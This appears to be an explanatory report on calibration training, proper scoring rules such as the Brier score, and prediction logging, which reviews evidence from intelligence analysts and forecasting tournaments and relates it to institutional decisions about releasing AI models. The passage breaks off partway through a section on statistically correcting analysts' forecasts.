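# Calibration training for individuals and institutional decisions about AI

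## What calibration is and how it could reach a decision

Calibration training teaches people to state probabilities that match how often they turn out to be right. Trainees put a percentage on each of many statements, check their percentages against which statements were true, and adjust. When a well-calibrated person gives things an 80% chance, for example, about 80% of them happen. Psychologists have studied the skill since the 1950s, weather forecasters have practised something like it for longer, and companies now sell courses in it.

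Decisions about artificial intelligence depend on many probabilities that people have to estimate. A company with a new model has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards. Government agencies choose which models to test and whether to restrict any of them. Legislators may also set rules on the pace of development, such as a compulsory wait before a company trains a much stronger system. Each choice depends partly on how likely it is, for instance, that outsiders will get round a safeguard or that a test has missed a dangerous ability. If the people who estimate these probabilities are systematically overconfident, a few hours of calibration training could be an inexpensive way to improve the decisions, depending on what the training changes and what happens to the estimates after the trained people hand them over.

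### Calibration, overconfidence and resolution

A single outcome is weak evidence about calibration, because someone who gives an event a 70% chance may have been right to do so even if it doesn't happen. Calibration has to be judged over many predictions. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the example of a clearly miscalibrated judge who assigns 70% to 10,000 independent statements, of which only 25 are true. The paper calls people overconfident if the statements they give 80% come true 70% of the time, and underconfident if those statements come true 95% of the time. Below 50%, overconfidence means giving probabilities that are too low, such as 5% for statements that come true 10% of the time.

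Overconfidence is more common than underconfidence. *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* reports that on moderately difficult questions, people who say they are 90% sure are typically right about 75% of the time. People are even more overconfident when they give ranges. When researchers asked for a range so wide that the true value would fall outside it only 2% of the time, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that 20 to 50% of the true values fell outside. Underconfidence is less well known, but it is also a problem. Kelly and Mandel (2024) point out in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* that an estimate hedged more than the evidence warrants gives readers less information than the analyst has.

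Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that people who reason consistently but do not learn outcomes as they go should expect to be well calibrated only on events they regard as independent. If ten questions all depend on the result of one election, a sensible forecaster can do very badly or very well on all of them. Kadane and Lichtenstein also suggested that efforts to train people in calibration "may be misplaced".

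The usefulness of a probability depends on resolution as well as calibration. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. A forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain before every wet day and a 40% chance before every dry one has perfect resolution and poor calibration. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, describe the two as independent attributes, and the difference between them limits what calibration training can do.

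### The Brier score, worked through

Forecasters measure both at once with a score that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. Each event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared difference between that number and the stated probability. In the version used here, scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

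Forecaster A gives each of 100 events a 30% chance, and 30 of them happen. The gap between forecast and outcome is 0.7 for the 30 events that happen, which squares to 0.49, and 0.3 for the other 70, which squares to 0.09. The average squared gap is 0.21. A is perfectly calibrated, since 30% of the events A gave a 30% chance happened, but has no resolution, because A gave every event the same forecast.

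Forecaster B tries to tell them apart:

| B's forecast | Number of events | Number that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| 5% | 60 | 6 | 10% |

B is overconfident at both ends, but B's Brier score of 0.1675 is still comfortably better than A's. The first group has 24 squared gaps of 0.04 and 16 of 0.64, which add up to 11.2. The second has 6 of 0.9025 and 54 of 0.0025, which add up to 5.55. The total is 16.75, and dividing it by the 100 events gives 0.1675.

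The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split such a score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty measures how hard the events are to predict. It equals the score of somebody who always states the overall frequency, as A does, so here it is 0.21. Resolution measures how far the frequencies in B's groups are from the overall 30%. In the first group 60% of the events happened, and in the second 10%, so the squared distances are 0.09 and 0.04. Weighted by each group's share of the 100 events (40 and 60), they give 0.036 + 0.024 = 0.06. Calibration error compares what B said with what happened in each group. The squared distances are 0.04 (80% against 60%) and 0.0025 (5% against 10%), and the same weights give 0.016 + 0.0015 = 0.0175. So B's score is 0.21 − 0.06 + 0.0175 = 0.1675.

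Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives these parts a more practical interpretation. If B had said 60% instead of 80%, and 10% instead of 5%, the score would have been 0.15. The improvement of 0.0175 equals the calibration error, so perfect recalibration would reduce B's score by only about a tenth. To score below 0.15, B would have to know more about the events, enough to identify some of the 16 that B rated likely but that didn't happen.

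Even the 0.15 is slightly optimistic, because the corrected figures of 60% and 10% come from the same 100 events used to score them, and the next hundred will differ. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that a split computed from past forecasts gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could reach. The baseline also needs care. Murphy devised the split for repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Lichtenstein and colleagues note that on a quiz of unrelated questions, the uncertainty term may reflect only the order in which somebody arranged the right answers. If a trend or a season makes events easy to predict, Siegert would compare the forecaster with a reference that already uses that pattern, since beating the plain average is then easy.

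An employer who holds B's record could correct B's estimates without sending B on a course, by reading every 80% as 60%. Zhu and Ebert say that such statistical correction is in principle always possible for calibration and never for resolution. Lichtenstein and colleagues saw several difficulties with it. The correction fits only if the new questions are about as hard as the old ones. An expert who suspects that someone is discounting the figures may inflate them to compensate. The adjusted chances of rival outcomes may also no longer add up to 100%. They thought training people was the more fruitful approach, though in 1976 the evidence gave them only "modest optimism" about it.

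### Scores that reward honesty

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier complained that a forecaster may find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". His rule removes the temptation to misreport. If a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.21, where lower is better. If she says 100%, it is 0.30, and if she says 50%, it is 0.25. If Brier had used the gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, she would have done best by claiming certainty.

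Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. It is much harsher on misplaced certainty. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it 99% has a Brier penalty about a fifth larger than one who gave it 90%, while the logarithmic penalty is twice as large. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Both rules reward honesty, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) warn in their review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, that two proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is, so an organization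 that picks a rule is also deciding which mistakes to penalise most.

Published Brier scores come on two scales. Brier added the squared gaps for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice those that count only "rain", and the worst possible score is 2. In his example, rain fell on 3 of 10 occasions, and always forecasting 30% scored 0.42, which is equivalent to Forecaster A's 0.21.

Properness also assumes that the forecaster cares about her average reward. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the example of an analyst paid by a quadratic rule like Brier's. If she reports her true belief about a project, she receives 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. If she reports 50%, she receives 75 either way. A cautious analyst may well report 50% to guarantee the 75, instead of reporting what she believes.

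### What training and logging consist of

Present-day courses are short. The one Kelly and Mandel gave to Canadian intelligence analysts, sold by the firm Hubbard Decision Research, takes three to four hours online. Trainees mark statements true or false with a confidence between 50% and 100%, and give ranges that they are 90% sure contain some number, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth. After each test they see how their results compare with what they expected. Between tests they learn habits such as assuming their answer is wrong and explaining why, or asking whether they would rather bet on their range or on a game with a known 90% chance of winning. If they prefer the game, the range is too narrow. The format comes from laboratory work. In 1958 Pauline and Joe Adams had people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and showed them their calibration after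 each of five sessions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, ran the classic version, with 11 sessions of 200 judgments and full feedback after each.

Prediction logging applies the same discipline to ordinary work. Someone writes down a dated probability on a question that events will settle, and later scores it. The Hubbard course ends by urging trainees to do this with their real estimates. Weather services adopted the practice first. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, Government Astronomer for Western Australia, published the results of 1,951 predictions, each marked with his level of confidence. Those he marked almost certain came true 98.5% of the time, and those he marked doubtful 78.7%. Historians long credited Cooke with starting the practice, though Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, reports that parts of the reasoning are older. When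 Brier's colleagues began scoring their rain forecasts, some objected, partly, Brier thought, because they were disillusioned by how seldom they could forecast rain with any certainty. By 1968 the Weather Bureau held calibration records from across the United States, and its forecasts for the nearest period were off by an average of three percentage points.

### From a trained person to a decision

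*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three qualities that people confuse: whether a forecast matches what the forecaster believes, whether it matches what happens, and whether it benefits the people making decisions. The first two do not guarantee the third. The online guide *Forecast verification*, by the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but helps almost nobody. Conversely, a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly, yet can still be very useful to the person writing the public forecast.

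An institution's route is longer than Murphy's, because the person who makes the estimate seldom makes the decision. Managers at an AI company might ask an analyst how likely it is that outsiders will defeat a new model's safeguards within a month of release. Like Forecaster B, she would once have said 80% when the record of such judgments supports 60%.

The training first has to change the analyst's own judgment about safeguards, a subject on which she will have had far less feedback than on Shakespeare's birthday. She then has to report that judgment. In 1,095 rain predictions published in 1951, eight professional forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities that were too high over most of the range. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected hedging, since the public more readily forgives a forecast of rain that doesn't come than a failure to warn of rain that does. An analyst who expects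 blame only for the risks she understated has the same reason to keep her stated estimate at 80%.

Next, her figure has to become the company's estimate. If the company averages her answer with those of seven colleagues who took no course, her correction of 20 points moves the average by 2.5 points. If a senior manager instead settles on a number after a meeting, her correction may not change the estimate at all.

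The estimate then has to reach the decision-maker in time and with its meaning intact. If a briefing replaces the figure with "likely", the correction is lost, because the word could mean either 60% or 80%. The correction is also lost if the briefing arrives after the company has announced the release date. In government, the estimate usually goes through more stages. A testing body may pass its findings to a department, which advises a minister, who weighs them against matters the testers never considered.

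The last step is the choice itself, which a more accurate probability may not change. Executives who would delay the release at either 60% or 80% will delay it whichever figure they are given. Others may understand the figure and release the model anyway, because a competitor is about to release one or because their pay depends on it. More accurate probabilities do not change those motives, but a rule that changed what the executives stand to gain or lose might alter the decision even if the forecast stayed the same.

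## What training changes in a person's judgment

After a calibration course, an overconfident analyst who used to say 80% will probably give lower figures. That helps her, but the same course could make a well-calibrated colleague's estimates worse. Training might also teach people to tell their sound judgments from their shaky ones, which would be more useful, but there is little sign that short courses do this.

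### A commercial course, step by step

The Hubbard course that the Canadian analysts took has six video modules and six tests. Each test mixes true/false statements with 90% ranges, ten of each in the first two tests and twenty of each in the other four. That makes 200 judgments, compared with the 2,200 that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked of their trainees.

Trainees take the first test before any instruction. The second module explains overconfidence and then gives trainees their results in two forms. Outcome feedback lists the correct answers. Performance feedback compares how many answers a trainee got right with how many her stated confidence implied. Kelly and Mandel list studies in which outcome feedback improved calibration, and others in which people overcorrected or grew more confident with hindsight. Performance feedback has a somewhat better record, but it has also failed.

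The course's third module teaches the equivalent bet test, in which a trainee chooses between betting on her answer and playing a game with known odds. If she is 80% sure that a true/false statement is true, the game is a wheel with an 80% chance of winning. She lowers her figure if she prefers the wheel, raises it if she would rather bet on her answer, and keeps adjusting until she has no preference. She tests each end of a range separately. She moves the lower end until betting that the true value lies above it seems as good as spinning a wheel with a 95% chance of winning, then does the same for the upper end, betting that the value lies below it. She is then 90% sure that the range contains the true value, with a 5% chance left beyond each end.

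The test can only reveal what the trainee already believes. If she is sure of a wrong answer, she will prefer betting on it to spinning the wheel, and will raise her confidence further.

In the fourth module, trainees learn that most people prefer the wheel and widen their ranges, but not by enough. The module advises them to start with an extremely wide range and narrow it. They also learn to assume that an estimate is wrong and explain why, which the psychologist Gary Klein calls a premortem. For example, someone estimating the population of Toronto might say that she hardly knows the city, and widen her range.

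The fifth module adds three more tests, with rules for interpreting the results. Trainees are not yet calibrated if their expected and actual scores on the 20 true/false questions differ by more than two, and they are probably overconfident if their ranges contain fewer than 14 of 20 true values. Twenty questions are too few to make the true/false rule reliable. A well-calibrated trainee who is 80% sure of every answer should expect to get 16 right, but by chance alone her score will differ from that by more than two about one time in six, and she might then try to correct a fault she doesn't have. The rule for ranges is much safer, because someone whose ranges really do contain 90% of true values will score below 14 only about once in 400 tests.

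### Seventy analysts before and after

Kelly and Mandel tested this course because an intelligence organization that already used it asked whether it worked. The Canadian government bought the licences at the regular price, and Hubbard's only role in the study was to check the course description. About a week before the course, seventy analysts answered 20 true/false questions and gave 20 ranges, all about the populations of large cities. They answered a matched set after the course, typically the next day.

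The analysts were overconfident when they gave ranges and underconfident on true/false questions. Across both rounds, the ranges that should have contained 90% of the true values contained only 56%. The analysts answered 78% of the true/false questions correctly but stated an average confidence of only about 66%.

After the course, participants were less confident in both their ranges and their true/false answers. Their ranges became much better calibrated, with the average calibration error falling by about one standard deviation. On the true/false questions, they became even more underconfident. They also got slightly fewer of these questions right (76%, down from 80%, a difference that could be chance), so their stated confidence must have fallen by more than four points.

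Averaged over the two formats, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1. They look almost perfectly calibrated only because the average combines ranges that were still too narrow with true/false percentages that had become even more underconfident. Kelly and Mandel point out that the course would have looked highly effective if tested with range questions alone, and harmful if tested with true/false questions alone.

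The study had no control group, so it can't show how much the analysts would have changed just by taking a second test. Matching the two sets of questions for difficulty and familiarity rules out an easier second set as the explanation, but the first test alone could still have made the analysts more careful.

### A two-minute warning

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) did have a control group, and many more participants. Between 2015 and 2023, Friedman surveyed 1,894 security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners while they were studying at defence colleges. About three quarters were serving military officials. They made 63,130 judgments on statements, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they were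 completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Each official could take only one survey, so Friedman could not run a full course. Instead, he showed 689 randomly chosen officials a short text before they began. It explained that earlier participants had been overconfident, illustrated this with a graph, and added that nearly all of them would have scored better if they had been less certain. Officials spent an average of two minutes on it. Their Brier scores averaged 0.274 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not seen the text.

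A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Yet even the warned officials scored worse than the 0.250 they would have gotten by answering 50% to every question. They did know something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence worsened their scores more than that knowledge improved them.

The arithmetic shows how caution alone can improve a score. Take the statements that officials rated at 90%, of which 57% were true:

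| Stated probability | Average Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.354 |
| 80% | 0.298 |
| 57% | 0.245 |
| 50% | 0.250 |

Lowering stated confidence from 90% to 80% improves the score by 0.056 and requires no knowledge of which statements are true. Friedman estimates that 91% of the warned group's gain came from this kind of added caution, though the margin of error includes 100%. The warned group's answers were on average 23 percentage points from 50%, compared with 28 in the control group.

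These were quick answers to a survey with little at stake, and Friedman presents them as a measure of intuition. Some analysts' real reports may have the opposite bias.

### An hour of training and a year of forecasts

The longest-running trials come from the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by the research arm of US intelligence between 2011 and 2015. Calibration was one part of the team's debiasing training, a course of at most an hour on avoiding errors of judgment. The course also covered common biases, how to average independent estimates, when to trust a statistical model, and how to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past.

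Every year the project randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training. The volunteers then gave probabilities on questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and could revise their forecasts until the answer was known. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the trained group did better in all four years. The paper uses Brier scores that run from 0 to 2, on which a forecaster who always says 50% on a yes/no question scores 0.50.

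| Year | No training | Training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The article's text and table give conflicting results for the fourth year. The text says the trained forecasters had the worse average, but the table shows the reverse. The table must be right, because it fits both the raw scores and the 7% improvement reported in the text.

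The untrained forecasters comfortably beat the 50% benchmark, unlike Friedman's officials. They chose their questions, had time to look things up, and were less overconfident. Events that the project's forecasters gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time, while statements that the officials gave a 95% chance were true 62% of the time. A course that only lowered confidence would have had less room to improve the forecasters' judgments.

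Chang and colleagues think much of the improvement came from using base rates. In the fourth year they asked trained forecasters to tick the principles behind each forecast. Forecasts that relied on a comparison with similar past events had an average error score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 where forecasters ticked nothing and 0.49 in the untrained group. This suggests that base rates helped, but forecasters ticked this principle on fewer than one explanation in ten, and they may have used it mostly on questions where a good base rate was easy to find. The first year's results also give reason for doubt, because a second course that didn't centre on base rates improved scores by 11%. It taught people to question assumptions and imagine best and worst cases, much as intelligence agencies already do.

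Part of the benefit may have come from extra work. In the third year, trained forecasters made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question, compared with 1.9 for untrained forecasters. People who updated their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate, and Chang and colleagues attribute some of the training effect in the first and third years to this updating. An organization could get that part of the benefit by asking staff to revisit their estimates.

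The evidence that training helps newcomers is also weaker than the yearly averages suggest. From the second year on, many participants were returning forecasters, whom the project kept in the same group as before. Among new forecasters, the gains were 10%, 3% and 7% in years two to four. None was statistically significant by itself, though all were positive. Returning forecasters gained more, but training may have affected who chose to return.

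Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, returned to the same tournament and found no overall effect of training on newcomers' accuracy. Using a different measure of accuracy, they compared 214 trained and 199 untrained forecasters who were new in the second, third or fourth year, and the two groups scored almost the same. The training had still changed how people reasoned. Trained forecasters wrote longer explanations with more statistics and facts. These habits usually go with accuracy, but the trained forecasters in this sample weren't reliably more accurate.

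The analysis leaves out the first year, when everyone was new and the gain was 10%. Together, the two papers suggest that an hour of this training improves a newcomer's score by 0% to 10%.

A smaller trial also suggests a modest benefit. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice (2023) had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more challenging version of the app's training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The result depends on matching students by recorded characteristics, so unrecorded differences could still have affected it. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

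### Better self-knowledge, or only less confidence?

After training, Kelly and Mandel's analysts lowered their confidence both where it had been too high and where it had been too low. If training had improved their sense of what they knew, they would have raised it in the second case. The course itself put more emphasis on overconfidence. Its tables showed two degrees of overconfidence and only one of underconfidence, and in the premortem people look for reasons to doubt an estimate but never for reasons to trust it.

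Kelly and Mandel also found that gains on the two formats were unrelated. Analysts whose ranges improved a lot were no more likely than others to improve on the true/false questions (the correlation was −0.06). Kelly and Mandel take this as further evidence that the course shifted confidence without improving self-knowledge. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shifts in confidence were also uncorrelated across formats (−0.10). If the course had made some analysts generally more cautious than others, those analysts should have lowered their confidence most on both formats. Tests of 20 questions may be too noisy to reveal a link, or widening a range and lowering a percentage may be separate habits.

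The experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (November 2026) separates the two explanations more cleanly. In it, 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed a type that can indicate cancer. They practised first with the right answers, then with predictions from an image-recognition model that was right about 94% of the time, and finally took a test with no help. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were much closer to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the model's verdicts.

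Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. When they said 90%, they were right about two thirds of the time before and about 77% of the time afterwards, based on averages from the paper's statistical model, so they were still overconfident. They improved no more than the other groups at telling the two types of cell apart.

The researchers then checked whether these participants had learned which cells deserved more confidence. They statistically corrected everyone's answers, before and after, for general overconfidence or underconfidence. This removes the effect of an across-the-board drop in confidence, so any remaining improvement has to come from better judging which answers deserve more confidence. Hardly any improvement remained, and no more than in the group that had seen only verdicts. The participants had picked up the model's general level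 of caution without learning which cells were hard. The analysis was exploratory, and the participants were novices at a visual task, but the result fits what happened to the analysts and the officials.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, gave some people feedback on their calibration and others information about the subject they were judging. The feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve people's ability to tell true from false. The information improved that ability but made people more overconfident. An employer who wants staff to improve in both respects would have to provide both kinds of training.

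The main evidence on the other side comes from the Good Judgment Project, where training improved resolution as well as calibration, according to Chang and colleagues. That training taught people to look up how often similar things had happened, so it may have given forecasters better evidence without making them better at judging how much they knew.

If a course mainly lowers confidence, its value depends on who takes it. If a course moved all of the overconfident Forecaster B's forecasts ten points towards 50%, B's Brier score would improve from 0.1675 to 0.1555, on the scale from 0 to 1. The same shift would worsen the score of a calibrated colleague who gave the same events 60% and 10%, from 0.15 to 0.16, which is almost as large a change. Kelly and Mandel therefore advise organizations to consider which way their experts err before buying training. A short test on questions like those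 the staff handle would give a first indication.

Lower confidence can still improve more than a person's score, because it can lead them to look for help. Sieck and Arkes (2005) asked people to predict whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, and let them consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. Most people rarely looked at the equation and predicted less accurately than it did. In two experiments, feedback on outcomes and calibration failed to reduce their overconfidence. In a third experiment, more intensive calibration feedback reduced it, and people then relied on the equation more and judged better without needing to learn anything new about jurors.

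People seem to improve much less when they state probabilities without seeing the results. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), people predicted how well they would do on a memory task and chose when to set themselves reminders. Those who made predictions and received feedback became better calibrated and made better choices about reminders. Making predictions without feedback did not significantly reduce bias.

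### How long the effect lasts

Several of the clearest results come from the studies that covered the shortest time. Most of Kelly and Mandel's analysts took the second test within five days of the course, Friedman's officials answered their questions minutes after the warning, and the novices who judged blood cells did everything in one session. Friedman acknowledges that a warning may only prime people to be careful for a while, and suggests testing them repeatedly to find out.

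The Good Judgment Project followed people for longer, in tournaments that lasted about eight to ten months each. When Chang and colleagues scored the forecasts day by day, the trained groups were ahead at the start of each year and still ahead at the end. An hour of training can evidently have effects that last most of a year. But these forecasters were practising all that time and could see their scores and rankings, unlike an analyst who takes a course and goes back to work that nobody scores.

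Data from the returning forecasters also can't show how long the effects of training last without practice. The project put trained people who came back for another year into the trained group again, and it revised the course from year to year. Their advantage could come from the first hour of training, later instruction, or the forecasting they did in between.

The effects of longer training may last longer. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (2026) reports that a college class reduced some biases by more than 0.8 standard deviations, and that these large reductions lasted at least 16 months after the class ended. The paper describes the effects of debiasing in general as often modest and short-lived. The class covered a broader range of reasoning errors than calibration training does, and it took far more of the students' time than an hour-long course would.

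No one has yet retested people several months after a short calibration course without practice in between. Until someone does, an organization that pays for a course has little reason to assume that one session will be enough.

### Whether it carries over to new subjects

Calibration courses use general-knowledge questions because the answers are already available, but employers care about estimates on other subjects, where feedback may take months. Greater caution seems to carry over from one topic to another. In Kelly and Mandel's study, analysts trained on miscellaneous facts gave better ranges for city populations. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study, students did better on football questions after training that was not specifically about football.

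*A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* (2024) examines what transfers from one task to another. People practised one visual task, judging either letters or the colours of dots, while the experimenters skewed the feedback to make them more or less confident. Some then switched to the other task. Their confidence on the new task shifted with the feedback they had received on the old one, but their accuracy did not change. People can evidently carry a level of confidence into a task they have had no feedback on, whether or not it suits that task.

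The difficulty of the practice questions matters. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* describes an early experiment in which people answered 35 general knowledge questions, and half of them saw how they had done on the first five. Those five were hard, and people got only about half of them right. Seeing these discouraging results made people less confident on the remaining 30 questions, which helped because they had been overconfident.

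The same lesson could do harm if the later questions were easier. Kelly and Mandel suggest testing this by training people on hard questions and then giving them easy ones, on which they might be underconfident. Friedman's results are somewhat reassuring for people who move from facts to forecasts. The officials he studied were overconfident on both, and more so on forecasts, although he couldn't make the two sets of questions equally difficult. For people like them, practice on facts would at least move their confidence on forecasts in the right direction.

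It is harder to show that better reasoning carries over from training than to show that caution does. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials of debiasing lessons for students and pools results from 41. The average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. The true effect may be smaller, because all the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias and there were some signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Most of the studies tested people on the biases the lessons had targeted, and Swaryandini and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the benefit extends to decisions outside the classroom.

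Training can also help professionals with the kind of judgment they make for a living. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Training Reduces Confirmation Bias in National Risk Analysts*, tested most of the national risk analysts in one European country and a matched group of master's students. The analysts were less prone than the students to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, and a single training session reduced it in both groups. However, confirmation bias is a different fault from poor calibration, and gains on one may not carry over to the other. Kelly and Mandel's analysts did not improve equally even across two ways of asking about the same cities.

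## Logging and scoring predictions at work

A calibration course lasts a few hours, but an organization that logs its staff's predictions can give them feedback for years on the questions they handle at work. Managers can also use the log to see which way the staff err and correct the forecasts, even if nobody's judgment improves. Few organizations keep such a log, and even fewer have published the results.

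### Keeping a log

The first step is to write a question that someone can answer later. "Outsiders will get round the new model's safeguards" is too vague, because it has no deadline and people could argue about whether a partial success counts. An AI company could instead ask whether, within 30 days of release, an outside tester will get the model to comply with at least half of a fixed list of forbidden requests. The company should also say who will decide the answer, and what happens to the question if the release is cancelled.

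The forecaster then records a probability and the date. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation now called Coefficient Giving, built this step into the form that staff fill in when they recommend a grant. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes an optional table with columns for the confidence, the prediction, the deadline and the result, which is left blank at first. The form includes advice to scan the write-up for expectations or worries that could be turned into predictions. One entry was a prediction, with 70% confidence, that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018.

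After the deadline, someone has to check what happened. At Open Philanthropy this is usually the person who made the prediction, because they know the grantee best, but Prieto warns that they may unconsciously settle ambiguous cases in their own favour. The score also depends on where the information comes from. The charity evaluator GiveWell funded chlorine dispensers at village water points, expecting about half the people there to use them. According to GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the charity running the programme reported much higher use than independent surveyors later found. GiveWell now thinks that only about a sixth of people used the dispensers. If it had relied on the charity's routine figures, it would have rated its forecast as more accurate than it was.

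Once outcomes are known, the organization can calculate Brier scores and check calibration. Open Philanthropy's database charts each grantmaker's calibration, with error bars on each point.

The last step is to give forecasters their results. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and found that feedback on calibration improved their calibration. An occasional summary may work better than reporting every outcome as it arrives. *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* reports that people who learned the outcomes became less biased and stayed that way after the feedback stopped. But the feedback also made their forecasts more erratic, which in one experiment cancelled out the benefit. More feedback had no greater effect.

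### Six years of Canadian intelligence forecasts

The longest public record comes from the Canadian government's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat. Alan Barnes, who headed its Middle East and Africa division, gave his analysts a fixed set of terms, each with a number, so that "almost certain" meant a 9 in 10 chance. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports. Barnes was already tracking outcomes when he met David Mandel, a government behavioural scientist. Mandel writes in the magazine Policy Options that intelligence organizations hardly ever track outcomes, partly because it takes so much time.

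*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined reports that 15 analysts wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. The reports contained 3,881 judgments. Of these, 2,315 were unconditional forecasts, and 1,943 of those included a numerical probability. Two experts from outside the analysts' division looked up what had happened. They could clearly determine the outcome for about 80% of the forecasts with numerical probabilities, and 1,514 remained after a few other exclusions. In a typical forecast, an analyst judged it "very unlikely", or 1 in 10, that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months.

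The forecasts were very accurate. About 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The analysts were also well calibrated but somewhat underconfident, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers.

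Leaving out unclear forecasts could have made the analysts look more accurate than they were, so Mandel and Barnes tried adding them back. The score remained good in both tests, worsening to 0.090 when they added forecasts with ambiguous outcomes and to 0.097 when they instead added forecasts without numbers and treated each as 50%.

The questions may also have been easy, which is harder to rule out. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), found that the judgments highlighted as most important in the reports were as accurate as the rest, and that the most confident forecasts, presumably the easiest, separated events from non-events less well than the others. Neither result shows how somebody else would have done on the same questions. A person who always predicted no change might have scored well on many of them, including the one about offensive war.

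The Canadian research provides good evidence about how accurate analysts' forecasts were, but it leaves open whether analysts or managers did anything differently because of the scores. Mandel and Barnes suggested that regular feedback might make analysts less cautious, but they did not test this. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed about a decade of the research and again found high accuracy and underconfidence, though accuracy fell substantially if readers interpreted the verbal terms for themselves. They recommended that intelligence organizations use numbers and track their accuracy, which they noted most still did not do.

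Besides time, reluctance among intelligence staff is an obstacle to wider use. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (Lehner, Michelson and Adelman) reports that many people in US intelligence resist scientific measurement of forecasts and would rather have critics review the analysis. Canadian analysts were reluctant even to state numbers. Barnes found that they thought the numbers were hard to calculate and worried that the numbers would mislead, according to *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018).

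### Correcting forecasts without training anyone

Since the Canadian analysts were underconfident, a course that lowers confidence, as the one Kelly and Mandel studied did, would probably have made their forecasts worse. Mandel and Barnes instead corrected the forecasts afterwards, using this formula:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the analyst's probability and t is the corrected one. If a is 1, the forecast doesn't change. Values above 1 push forecasts away from 50%, and values below 1 pull them towards it, so an overconfident organization would need a value below 1. Mandel and Barnes tried values from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 gave the best calibration.

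The formula is easier to follow with odds, which it raises to the power a. A forecast of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Raising 3 to the power 2.2 gives about 11, and odds of 11 to 1 are a probability of about 92%.

The analysts' scale had only nine values, so Mandel and Barnes rounded each corrected forecast to the nearest one:

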